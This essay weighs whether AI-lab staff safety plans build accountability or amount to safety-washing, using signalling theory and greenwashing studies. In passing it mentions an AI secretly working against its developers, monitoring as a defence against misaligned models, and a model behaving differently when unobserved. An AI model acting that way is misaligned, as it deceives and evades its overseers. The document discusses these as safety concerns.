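# Safety plans written by AI lab staff: accountability tool or safety-washing?

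## Staff-written safety plans and how they differ from company commitments

A staff plan is a public account, signed by one or more employees, of what an AI company should do to make powerful AI safe. The company has not adopted it as policy. One of the best known is *The Checklist*, which Sam Bowman published in September 2024 while leading a technical safety research group at the AI company Anthropic. It lists the goals that Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would have to meet for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well. Bowman drew heavily on discussions with colleagues and shared the piece with permission. "Nothing here is a firm commitment on behalf of Anthropic", he wrote, adding that most people at the company would disagree with at least a few of his major points.

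Critics of staff-written safety plans say a thoughtful plan gives the company credibility without obliging it to carry the plan out. Defenders say the plan gives outsiders a public standard for judging the company's later conduct and its staff's resignations and disclosures.

### Scaling frameworks and the calls for something fuller

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each has a scaling framework, an official policy that links dangerous capabilities in a model to required safeguards: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

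The three policies had much the same structure in 2025, according to *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025). Each company tests a model for dangerous capabilities during development. If the tests show, for example, that the model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education to make a biological weapon, the company puts safeguards against misuse and theft in place before release. All three companies tracked biological threats, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, but their commitments differed in strength. OpenAI committed to pausing training of any model that reached its "Critical" level of risk, whereas Google DeepMind wrote that it might put development on hold, and that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

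A scaling framework is a company commitment, meaning a statement the company issues as its own policy or promise, whether or not a law enforces it. The company can still revise it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Reviewing the new version in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed that Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so the arrangement rests on trust. A staff plan such as the Checklist is one employee's advice, so Anthropic can depart from it without going back on a position of its own, as it would by departing from its policy or loosening it.

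In their 2025 frameworks, the companies focused more on misuse by people than on misalignment, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic graded its safeguards by AI Safety Levels, but as of September 2025 it had not defined the safeguards for level 4 and had not defined level 5 at all. Readers could learn what would trigger the next set of precautions, but not how the company expected to make a far more capable model trustworthy.

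Requests for that missing account go back at least to late 2022. OpenAI had published a description of its approach to alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to act as intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, thought the approach was wrong but praised OpenAI for publishing it. In a post written up by their colleague Rob Bensinger, they challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, with sensitive details blurred where necessary. They argued that writing a plan forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where it can notice contradictions and work out what to change when new evidence arrives. They also asked readers for independent assessments of OpenAI's approach, and *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* was one of the replies.

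Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made the same request more urgently in January 2025. In *What's the short timeline plan?* he took seriously the possibility that an AI system could replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027, and argued that acting without a clear plan was becoming irresponsible. He wanted companies to publish detailed plans, without secret information, so that governments, academics and civil society could criticise and improve them. He thought scaling policies had been a great step in the right direction but lacked detail. He included the Checklist among existing proposals that were inadequate given the stakes, though he acknowledged that Bowman had probably not intended it as an extensive plan.

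Hobbhahn's own sketch starts from two minimum conditions: that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model), and that the first AI system to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly working against its developers. He wrote that a better plan than his would state where the risk comes from, how large the company expects it to be, and how much of it the company is willing to accept.

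These were requests to organisations. A staff plan can supply the reasoning and much of the detail, and the research community can criticise it just as well, but it is not a statement by the organisation of what it intends to do. A published plan may also be inadequate. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Anthropic staff had by then published several documents about how to approach the problem, but Hubinger's complaint was that nobody had a solution.

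### Four features and five kinds of document

A safety plan is most clearly a staff plan when an employee signs it as an individual, it appears on a personal site or a forum, the employer has at most given permission, and the author states that it does not bind the employer. The Checklist meets all four conditions.

Several similar kinds of document meet only some of these criteria. An executive may write an essay for the company's site, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did in September 2026. A research team may publish its agenda, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) did at Google DeepMind in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Employees may sign an open letter, usually to ask somebody else to act. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed one asking for protection from retaliation when they speak about risks (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI,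 Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). In the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, more than 1,200 employees asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Their personal comments show that they disagree among themselves (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

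| Kind of document | Example | Who signs | Where it appears | Who approved it | What it disclaims or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff plan | *The Checklist* | One employee | The author's own site, later a forum | Anthropic allowed publication | Any firm commitment by the company |
| Executive's essay | Pachocki's essay | One executive | OpenAI's site | OpenAI hosts it | Personal belief stands beside statements of what OpenAI will do |
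| Team research agenda | Shah and colleagues | 30 named researchers | A research paper, announced on the company's site | Google DeepMind presents it as its views | The approach is exploratory and will change |
| Scaling framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The company | The company's site | The company, as policy | The company can revise it |
| Employee open letter | "Pacing the Frontier" | More than 1,200 employees of several companies | The statement's own website | The signers | Signing does not imply agreement on everything |

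Google DeepMind's paper carries 30 names, more than any staff plan discussed here, yet it is much closer to the company, so the number of signatures is not enough to tell a staff plan from a company one. The paper is about how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without causing harm on a scale that would significantly damage humanity. Shah and colleagues define AGI as AI at the level of the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and set aside accidents and society-wide effects. They write that Google DeepMind already applies the misuse strategy through its Frontier Safety Framework, so that part of the agenda rests on official policy. For misalignment, they describe two lines of defence. The developer first tries to train a model that does not pursue unwanted goals, then adds monitoring and access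 controls in case the training has failed.

When the paper came out in April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced it by saying "we're sharing our views on AGI safety and security". No comparable announcement accompanied the Checklist. Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the paper, described it more modestly in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He called it a technical research agenda that the team published partly to expose it to criticism. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still refer readers to the paper for the safety team's overarching vision.

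Outsiders have not always described the paper so modestly. Mowshowitz titled his commentary *On Google's Safety Plan* and objected that the paper lacked commitments a plan ought to contain. The paper assumes that AI capabilities will not leap suddenly. If they did, he argued, someone at the company would have to raise the alarm under heavy pressure not to, and the company would need strong commitments in advance about who may do so and what happens next. A research agenda sets out which problems a team is working on and why, but it does not settle what the company will do when research results conflict with commercial pressure.

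### Early and recent staff plans

Jan Leike was publishing documents of this kind in his personal newsletter, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, two years before the Checklist, while he worked on alignment at OpenAI. In "A minimal viable product for alignment", dated 29 March 2022, he proposed that researchers build an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research, and use it to align more capable successors, rather than try to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. He reasoned that the field had more ideas than people to pursue them, and that judging a proposal is often easier than inventing one. The main drawback he identified was that such a system might speed up general AI progress even more than alignment research.

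OpenAI's official description of its approach followed later in 2022. Leike says on his home page that he developed it. On 5 December, within nine months of publishing his own proposal, he returned to his newsletter to defend the company's text in a personal capacity, answering common objections in the post *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. A critic noted in *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T* that OpenAI had called its text an approach to alignment research, not a plan for existential safety, but thought it could still be criticised as a plan.

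Leike later moved to Anthropic but kept the same approach. In January 2026 he argued in the same newsletter, in *Alignment is not solved*, that the task is to build a model as good as human researchers at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and that such a model was now in sight. A staff plan differs in practice from a company commitment because its author can take it to a new employer, and the former employer is no more bound by it than before. The 2026 post also lacks a formal disclaimer, so readers have to infer its status from the signature and the venue. Leike makes this harder by writing "we" throughout and reporting results from Anthropic's internal work.

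Other documents by Anthropic staff are harder to classify as personal plans or company commitments. Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, from November 2025, is a public adaptation of a document he wrote for colleagues, though he speaks for himself. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay, proposes accepting that researchers will not understand alignment well in time, and building many largely independent checks to catch a misaligned model. When a check raises a warning, developers would look for the cause, rewind part of the training and try again. Much of the essay is in the first person singular, as a personal plan would be, but it appears on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog and includes this sentence near the end: "Anthropic is committed to investing seriously in the kinds of measures described here". That is a loose company commitment within an individual's argument,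 so the four features have to be applied to the essay passage by passage.

At OpenAI, the nearest equivalent to the Checklist is *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, which Boaz Barak, a member of the company's alignment team and a professor of computer science at Harvard, published on a personal blog in January 2025. It carries the notice "These are my opinions, not those of my employer or colleagues". It meets the tests of signature, venue and disclaimer, although it sets out positions on AI safety more than steps for a company to take. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay that tries to map the risks of powerful AI and begin a "battle plan" against them. He also used his own website, but as chief executive he can turn his opinions into company policy in a way that Bowman and Barak cannot.

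Approval is the hardest of the four features for outsiders to judge, because permission, advice and endorsement can look alike. In his acknowledgments, Barak thanks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for feedback but cautions that Altman does not necessarily endorse any of the views. An entry on the blog Astral Codex Ten, collected under *Boaz Barak*, nevertheless described the post as "a useful window into OpenAI's current alignment thinking". Similarly, a commenter on *The Checklist* thanked Bowman for making his own perspective clearer and, implicitly, Anthropic's.

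## The charge of safety-washing

Safety-washing means gaining a reputation for safety from words or work that do not reduce risk to the same degree. Critics who make this charge about a staff member's plan can accept that its author is sincere, because their complaint is about the employer.

### From greenwashing to safety-washing

"Safety-washing" is a variation on "greenwashing", a word the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in the 1980s. He had noticed hotels asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, and concluded that the real aim was often profit. Business scholars have since defined greenwashing in at least two ways. *The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Magali Delmas and Vanessa Burbano, 2011) applies the term to a firm that has a poor environmental record and speaks well of it. *Greenwash* (Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell, 2011) applies it to a firm that discloses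 favourable facts and withholds unfavourable ones to look better than it is.

Scholl (2022) applied the idea to AI in *Safetywashing*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He began with the oil company Chevron, which by his account spends little on its two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California and many millions on television advertisements about it. He expected that as AI alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would present their projects as more helpful to alignment than they were. His example was a new company that planned to train AI models to use every programming interface in the world, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl guessed that the project would do more harm than good, though he knew the company's plans only from its website.

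He proposed the word because people notice a fault more easily once it has a name. He was probably not the first to use it, since a reader who commented on *Safetywashing* recalled hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018.

Six months after Scholl, Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, defined the term more fully as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when it isn't. One tactic on Vaintrob's list is to set up a safety team and feature it in the media while giving it little power. Another is to talk about safety but mean other qualities that the public wants, such as a model being unbiased. Vaintrob worried that safety-washing could weaken incentives as well as create false security, since a company that already has public approval has less reason to do the expensive work of earning it.

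Later writers have broadened the term. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a research paper with the same title as Scholl's post, applies it to gains in general capability that researchers present as progress on safety. This can happen when a safety benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, mostly measures how capable a model is. *How the AI safety community can counter safety washing*, an unfinished forum draft, extends the term to governments. Its main example is the statement from the Paris AI Action Summit, which has a single paragraph on safety and uses the phrase "trust and safety".

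### Lying, honest failure and selective disclosure

Suppose an alignment researcher publishes an essay listing ten safeguards that any developer of superhuman AI ought to have. The researcher's company has built two and has no schedule for the rest. The researcher believes every sentence, wants all ten built, and says openly that eight are missing. Nobody has lied or disclosed selectively, but the company still gains credit it hasn't earned if readers come away thinking it is on course to build all ten.

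Small changes to the story produce related faults. If the company announced that it had built five safeguards, it would be lying. If it publicised the two and kept quiet about the eight, it would be disclosing selectively, which is a common way to safety-wash but can also have an innocent reason, such as keeping security details from attackers. If it built all ten but they turned out to be too weak, its work would be sincere but inadequate. That would be safety-washing only if the company's reputation were better than the safeguards justified. When Marius Hobbhahn judged the Checklist inadequate, for instance, he was criticising its content, not accusing Bowman or Anthropic of safety-washing.

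From the start, Scholl thought the hotel signs probably did the environment a little good and that some of the people who put them up sincerely cared. But he suspected the hotels might care less about wasted water if water were cheaper. The same split can occur inside an AI company. One person writes the essay out of concern, another approves it because it seems harmless, and it helps the recruiting department, though nobody planned to deceive anyone.

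The charge is harder to prove for AI than for the environment. One reader of Vaintrob's post pointed out that outsiders can look at a company's carbon emissions or treatment of animals, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety. It is therefore as hard for a critic to show that a company's work does too little as it is for the company to show that it does enough.

### The critics' argument

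Critics seldom set out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Readers credit the company with the author's care.
2. The company takes on no cost or duty in return.
3. The credit buys the company something, such as recruits, leniency or weaker regulation.
4. The company's conduct does not improve to match.

The definition of safety-washing includes only the claims about credit and conduct. The claim about effort explains why a careless company could publish a safety plan as easily as a careful one, and the claim about what a company gains from the credit explains why outsiders should care.

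### Readers credit the company with the author's care

The obvious objection is that authors include disclaimers, as Bowman did, and readers of a long technical essay on a researcher's own site are unlikely to miss them. Some of the credit may also be deserved, because hiring people who think this way and letting them publish shows something true about a company.

Critics can answer that even when a disclaimer makes clear what the company has not promised, readers can still admire the company for employing such people. In responses to both the Checklist and Barak's post, a reader took the author's views as a guide to the employer's. In a comment under *Beware safety washing*, one reader complained that people worried about extinction from AI had been "far too placated" by the existence of safety teams at the big companies. These individual remarks do not show how common the reaction is.

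There is better evidence from consumer goods that good works improve a company's image. *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?* (Kim, Macey and Underhill, 2023) reports an experiment in which some participants, chosen at random, read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste. They rated the company as more moral and more credible than the other participants did. However, the pledges were Coca-Cola's own publicity, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain if an employee had written them and added that the company was not bound by them.

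### The company takes on no cost or duty

A defender can object that publishing a safety plan carries risks for the company. Critics, journalists and rivals can use any unsolved problems acknowledged in the essay against it. If the plan is specific enough to judge the company's conduct by, the company may later have to explain why it didn't follow it.

The reply is that outsiders learn something from a company's sacrifice only if a careless company would find it harder to make than a careful one. Economists call the extreme case, in which sending a message requires no sacrifice, "cheap talk". "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models a sender who knows some fact and sends such a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. It shows that how much the message can convey depends on how closely the two parties' interests agree.

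In their best-known example, the fact is a number, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to take an action equal to the number, and the sender wants the action to be higher than the number by a fixed amount. If that amount is a quarter or more, the receiver can learn nothing, because the sender has too much reason to exaggerate. If it is 0.1, the receiver can believe a claim that the number is below or above 0.3, but nothing more precise. The receiver then acts on the midpoint of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A sender whose number is 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so senders with lower or higher numbers have no reason to misreport which range they are in.

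An AI company that wants to look as careful as possible, whatever the truth, would claim to be careful either way, so readers should ignore its claims if they have nothing else to go on. A plan written by its staff can still be weak evidence of care, because a careful company is more likely to employ people who have a plan and to let them publish it. In this debate, such a plan is called a cheap signal, meaning a statement that a careless company can make about as easily as a careful one. A costly signal is an act that would be much harder for a careless company than for a careful one.

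An act is better evidence that a company is careful when careless companies are much less likely to perform it, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose a reader thinks a company is equally likely to be careful or careless, and that 90% of careful companies and 70% of careless ones would let an employee publish a thoughtful safety essay. Of 200 companies, half of each kind, 90 careful and 70 careless ones would have such an essay, so seeing one should raise the reader's estimate that the company is careful from 50% to 56% (90 out of 160). If 60 of the careful companies and only 10 of the careless ones would perform some other act, seeing that act instead should raise the estimate to 86% (60 out of 70).

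| Evidence | Share of careful companies that supply it | Share of careless companies that supply it | Chance of "careful" if the reader sees it | Chance of "careful" if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety essay | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |
| Costly act | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The essay multiplies the odds that the company is careful by 9/7, and the costly act multiplies them by six. It would take about seven independent essays to raise the odds as much as one such act, and several essays from one company are not independent evidence. A reader who moves from 50% to 80% after one essay has given the company 24 points of unearned credit, because the evidence supports only about 56%.

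The last column supports the defenders' case. If most companies of either kind would publish an essay, a company without one looks considerably worse, at 25%. A reader who gives little credit for publishing should therefore also judge companies harshly for not publishing.

A critic writing in September 2026 argued for the more demanding kind of evidence and against treating the companies' publications leniently. The critic thought people in the alignment community still respond to these publications as they did early in the race to build advanced AI, with polite questions and an assumption of good faith, partly because they know the staff socially and find them well-meaning. Given the stakes and the speed of progress, the critic considered that attitude naive. The critic also argued that the companies control the scope of outside evaluations and the framing of their own reports, and included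 Pachocki's essay among publications whose main message is that the company is behaving responsibly.

The critic argued that employees work under enough pressure that outsiders should stop presuming good faith when there are reasons to doubt it, but did not claim that employees lack a conscience. The critic also granted that OpenAI and Anthropic had been more open than Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI. The critic ranked essays, reports and noncommittal statements as the weakest evidence and no longer accepted them as signs of good conduct, but considered an employee's refusal to work under bad policies a moderate signal. For companies, the critic listed seven acts from strongest signal to weakest and gave the probability that at least one leading company would perform each within a year.

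| Act, from strongest evidence to weakest | Probability within a year |
|---|---|
| Consistently support a US bill to pause AI development within three years, conditional on an international agreement | 1% |
| Devote more than 1% of training compute to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests, and keep a sixfold buffer on danger thresholds in external evaluations | 5% |
| Give up any right to approve what external evaluators publish | 10% |
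| Multiply the company's funding of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, by more than 100 | 30% |
| Publish an account of an incident before an outsider discovers it | 20% |
| Back a binding law that runs against its commercial interests and that it had publicly opposed | 40% |
| Support the "AI Kill Switch Act", a bill in the US Congress | 60% |

The calculation above requires an estimate of how much more likely a careful company is to perform an act than a careless one. These probabilities only forecast whether the act will happen, so they can't be used directly. For example, a careful company might oppose a pause bill because it thinks the bill is a mistake, and a careless company with large revenues could easily afford to increase its payments to an industry body a hundredfold. Giving up control over what evaluators publish is stronger evidence of care, because a company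 with something to hide would stand to lose much more by it. The critic described support for the Kill Switch Act, at the bottom of the list, as an easy step for a company that wanted to signal minimal adherence to its principles, which makes it little harder than publishing an essay.

The critic conceded that more pressure could lead the more open companies to publish less if it falls mainly on them. In Lyon and Maxwell's earlier mathematical model of greenwashing, an activist group that punishes a firm for selective disclosure can likewise make the firm less forthcoming under some conditions. As a remedy, the critic proposed that the organisations that rate AI companies mark them down for failing to publish a safety framework or disclose incidents.

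### The credit buys something

The most direct benefit to a company of appearing safety-conscious is recruitment. In a letter to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that lists jobs at AI companies, a critic argued that the companies use their alignment work to appear safety-conscious, which helps them attract idealistic engineers and avoid stricter safety requirements. The organisation withdrew one of the listings the critic had questioned and kept most of the others. A reader of the published letter replied that the public may also benefit from such recruits, because safety researchers inside a company can see what it is doing, influence colleagues who never think about the risks, and blow the whistle if its behaviour becomes reckless. The critic accepted this, provided that some of them do blow the whistle.

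Leniency is harder to measure. The critic of September 2026 compared AI companies with He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos that were carried to birth. Scientific elites condemned him quickly and harshly, while AI companies have faced no similar condemnation although, in the critic's view, much more is at stake. But He Jiankui broke an existing norm, and no comparable norm forbids training a more powerful model, so the gentler treatment of AI companies may have little to do with their good reputation.

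Outside AI, researchers have tested the claim that voluntary measures lead to weaker regulation. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, all groups that might demand stricter rules. They told participants about firms' voluntary environmental programmes and measured how much regulation they then wanted. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

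Kim and her colleagues make the best objection. They ran two experiments using real company pledges, with more than 2,800 participants in samples designed to represent the US population. In the first, reading about Coca-Cola's efforts on plastic waste had no statistically significant effect on support for a law requiring deposits on bottles. The reading improved Coca-Cola's image, but this didn't make the company meaningfully better at persuading people for or against the law.

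For their second experiment, Kim and colleagues chose conditions in which opinion should be easiest to change. They used neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees, the issue on which Malhotra and his co-authors had found their largest effect. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to limit the chemicals, with an endorsement from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Support for regulation rose by about 3 points out of 100 when the researchers compared separate groups and about 5 when they compared the same people before and after. Two reactions seemed to have opposite effects. Participants thought Walmart less likely to oppose regulation, which was associated with more support for regulation, but they also thought the problem was already being fixed, which was associated with less.

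The team also repeated the earlier test of an industry-wide programme and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support dropped by less than 2 points. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) found in two studies that announcements of changes to corporate practice can increase public support for legislation, with effects that differ by political orientation.

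These results make it doubtful that one company's good works greatly reduce the public's demand for regulation. Critics can still reply that Malhotra and his co-authors also tested activists and officials, while Kim and colleagues tested only the public. Kim and colleagues themselves say that their studies provide little evidence about firms that lobby regulators directly or about how activists choose their targets. Officials and activists are probably the most important audience for AI companies, since few members of the public will ever read a staff plan.

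### Conduct does not improve to match

The critic of September 2026 argued that the companies devote very little to the risk of misalignment, and that this alone undermines their rhetoric. The evidence was thin. It was mainly that the Frontier Model Forum has a small budget and that Anthropic and OpenAI had not repeated a joint exercise from August 2025 for their internal models. Neither is a measure of what the companies spend on their own alignment research. A defender can add that an essay may improve a company's conduct from within, by giving colleagues a shared list of problems and an argument to use in meetings, and that outsiders would see little of this.

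The chemical industry is a test of whether such soft influence is enough. In 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main US trade association for chemical companies created a programme called Responsible Care. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required each company to work on reducing its waste, for example, but let it choose its own target. Companies assessed their own progress once a year, and no third party had to check the assessments. During the 1990s, the association expelled no members for falling short.

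In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox asked whether members cleaned up faster than non-members. They used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of industry, and tracked yearly changes in how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

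Firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to join. After joining, members improved significantly more slowly than non-members on this measure. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but the estimate then relied only on companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore warned against concluding that the programme did harm, and were more confident that it had not made members improve faster. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

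There are innocent explanations. Members may have reported their emissions more scrupulously, or may already have made the easy reductions. The statistical models also accounted for only a small part of the variation between firms. King and Lenox favoured a less innocent explanation, that a common standard works as a "smoke screen". When every company has adopted the same principles, outsiders can no longer use small differences in behaviour to tell good firms from bad ones. As a remedy, they suggested penalties applied by "informed outsiders". They pointed to the US nuclear industry, whose own safety institute was backed by a government regulator and, by one scholar's account, was highly successful.

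The chemical industry did change its programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by saying that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the same article, Lenox attributed the industry's overall improvement mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency.

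### How far one employee's essay resembles a company programme

A staff plan places fewer obligations on a company than Responsible Care did. Chemical firms had to adopt the codes to belong to their trade association, and their chief executives signed the yearly self-assessments. Anthropic neither adopted the Checklist nor had its chief executive sign assessments against it. If a programme with those obligations failed to speed up its members' improvement, a single essay without them is unlikely to change a company's conduct merely by existing. Scaling frameworks are more like Responsible Care because they are official, several companies have them, and each company largely judges its own compliance.

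In their experiments on regulation, Malhotra and his co-authors similarly found that voluntary efforts reduced support for regulation most when a whole industry took part. In the later experiments, individual companies' efforts had little effect or slightly increased support. One employee's essay is a smaller effort than either. If AI companies' voluntary efforts do weaken the demand for regulation, their shared frameworks and joint commitments are more likely to be responsible than any staff plan.

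The smoke screen argument also fits staff plans badly. Responsible Care made companies look alike because they all adopted the same text, whereas Bowman, Barak and Leike wrote different plans, which readers can compare. But readers lack data to check the plans against. King and Lenox could test the chemical companies because US law required facilities to report their toxic emissions every year, and they noted that a similar investigation would be almost impossible in many industries.

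## The defence that plans create public yardsticks

Defenders of staff plans can concede that publishing one requires little of a company, because their case depends on what outsiders do with the text afterwards. Outsiders can use it as a yardstick, a published statement specific enough for them to judge later whether the company's conduct met it. Some defenders go further and say this makes the company accountable, but accountability requires more than a standard.

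### The parts of accountability

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, wanted a way to establish whether European officials and agencies were accountable. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The forum can be a journalist, a minister, a court or an audit office. The obligation can be informal, as when officials hold a press conference. The consequence can also be informal, such as a career ruined by bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose it. Many audit offices, for example, can only expose waste and rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister responsible.

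Openness alone does not meet this definition, because the actor must address a particular forum and feel obliged to do so. Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include possible penalties. Bovens includes them because he thinks the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information.

| Part of accountability | What a staff plan can supply | What it cannot supply |
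|---|---|---|
| Actor | A description of what a developer should do, sometimes naming the company | The company's agreement that the description applies to it |
| Forum | Interested readers, including journalists and researchers | A body with a recognised right to question the company |
| Duty to explain | The author's own reasons | A duty on the company to give its reasons |
| Judgement | A dated standard for judging conduct | Information about what the company did |
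| Consequence | Material for public criticism | A penalty |

A plan is most useful for judging a company's conduct. It can also help with answerability, the weaker half of accountability, in which others expect an actor to explain itself but have no set penalty to impose. A journalist who has read the plan can ask the chief executive why the company has not done what one of its own research leaders thought necessary. The plan does not oblige the chief executive to answer. Its author may well reply to questions, but an employee explaining an opinion does not amount to the company explaining its conduct.

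### From the plan to a price

The defenders' argument has four premises:

1. The plan records what an informed insider thought necessary at a given date.
2. Outsiders can observe whether the company did it.
3. They can put any gap to the company.
4. The company or its staff then pay some price.

A staff plan is evidence of what a company's experts knew, whatever its legal weight and even if it carries a disclaimer. Critics object that the disclaimer defeats the argument because a company cannot fall short of a promise it never made, but the argument does not depend on a promise. Suppose an engineer at a chemical plant publishes an article arguing that a certain safety valve needs replacing every year, and adds that the opinion is personal. The owner replaces the valve every five years, and in the fourth year it fails. The owner has broken no promise, but can hardly claim that nobody at the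 plant knew of the danger.

It is evidence of only one expert's view, though. Bowman expected colleagues to dispute parts of the Checklist, so a reader cannot assume that any particular item was the common view at Anthropic. Plans also go out of date. A company that skips a measure an employee recommended two years earlier may have found a better one. If it explains that publicly, with reasons that others can check, the plan has made the company somewhat more answerable even though the company never followed it.

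Outsiders can see whether a company has published a document, but they usually cannot see how well it protects its model weights or how much of its computing power goes to safety research. The same problem affects the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine AI companies. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, could not verify individual companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful. It left out spending on the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Plans may also leave sensitive details vague, as the 2022 challenge that Rob Bensinger wrote up allowed, and outsiders cannot check a step described only in the abstract.

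Asking a company about a gap is easier than getting an answer. The Future of Life Institute sent its nine companies a survey of 35 questions in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI did not. It was the first time since the Index began that xAI had not replied. The questions were about the companies' own policies and practices. A company asked about an employee's essay can also avoid answering by pointing to the disclaimer.

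The weakest premise is that somebody faces consequences when a plan isn't kept. The best evidence comes from climate policy, where companies set themselves targets with numbers and deadlines. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 firms whose targets for cutting greenhouse gas emissions ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and the other 320 had stopped mentioning the target by 2021 without reporting the outcome. Some of the 320 had replaced it with a more ambitious one. But among the dropped targets whose results could be worked out from the firm's emissions data, 63% would have been failures.

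Newspapers and other media covered only 3 of the 88 failures, and all three firms had admitted the failure in their sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues looked for a fall in the share price, worse media sentiment, lower environmental ratings or more shareholder proposals on the environment, and found no statistically significant penalty for the firms that missed their targets as a group. Further tests suggested that neither the pandemic nor the ambition of the targets explained this. Yet when the firms first announced the targets, their media sentiment and environmental ratings had improved significantly.

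This is close to ideal evidence for the critics of staff plans, since companies got credit for announcing targets and faced no penalty for missing them. The targets were also official and numerical, so they should have been easier to enforce than an employee's essay. Defenders can point to Kraft Heinz and FedEx, two of the three firms whose missed targets did get coverage. After the headlines, their shares fell by about 6% and 4% relative to what the researchers expected, and both received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a missed target can hurt a company if people hear about it. They also suggest a perverse incentive, since both firms had disclosed their failures.

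### Five tests of a usable yardstick

A sentence in a plan is more likely to lead to a question, an answer and a penalty if it is specific, has a date or a triggering event, can be checked by outsiders, concerns someone with the power to act, and has a consequence attached.

This invented sentence passes: "Before the company releases its next flagship model, the chief executive should publish an outside auditor's full report on whether the model behaves differently when it detects no monitoring. If the company releases the model without that report, I will resign and say why." This one, also invented, fails: "As models grow more capable, the field should invest seriously in making sure that oversight keeps pace."

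| Test | The sentence about the auditor's report | The sentence about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One document on one question | No measure of "seriously" or "keeps pace" |
| Date or trigger | The next flagship release | None, since models are always growing more capable |
| Checkable from outside | Anyone can see whether the report is out | Outsiders cannot see most of the investment |
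| Someone with power to act | The chief executive | "The field", which has no one in charge |
| Consequence | The author's public resignation | None |

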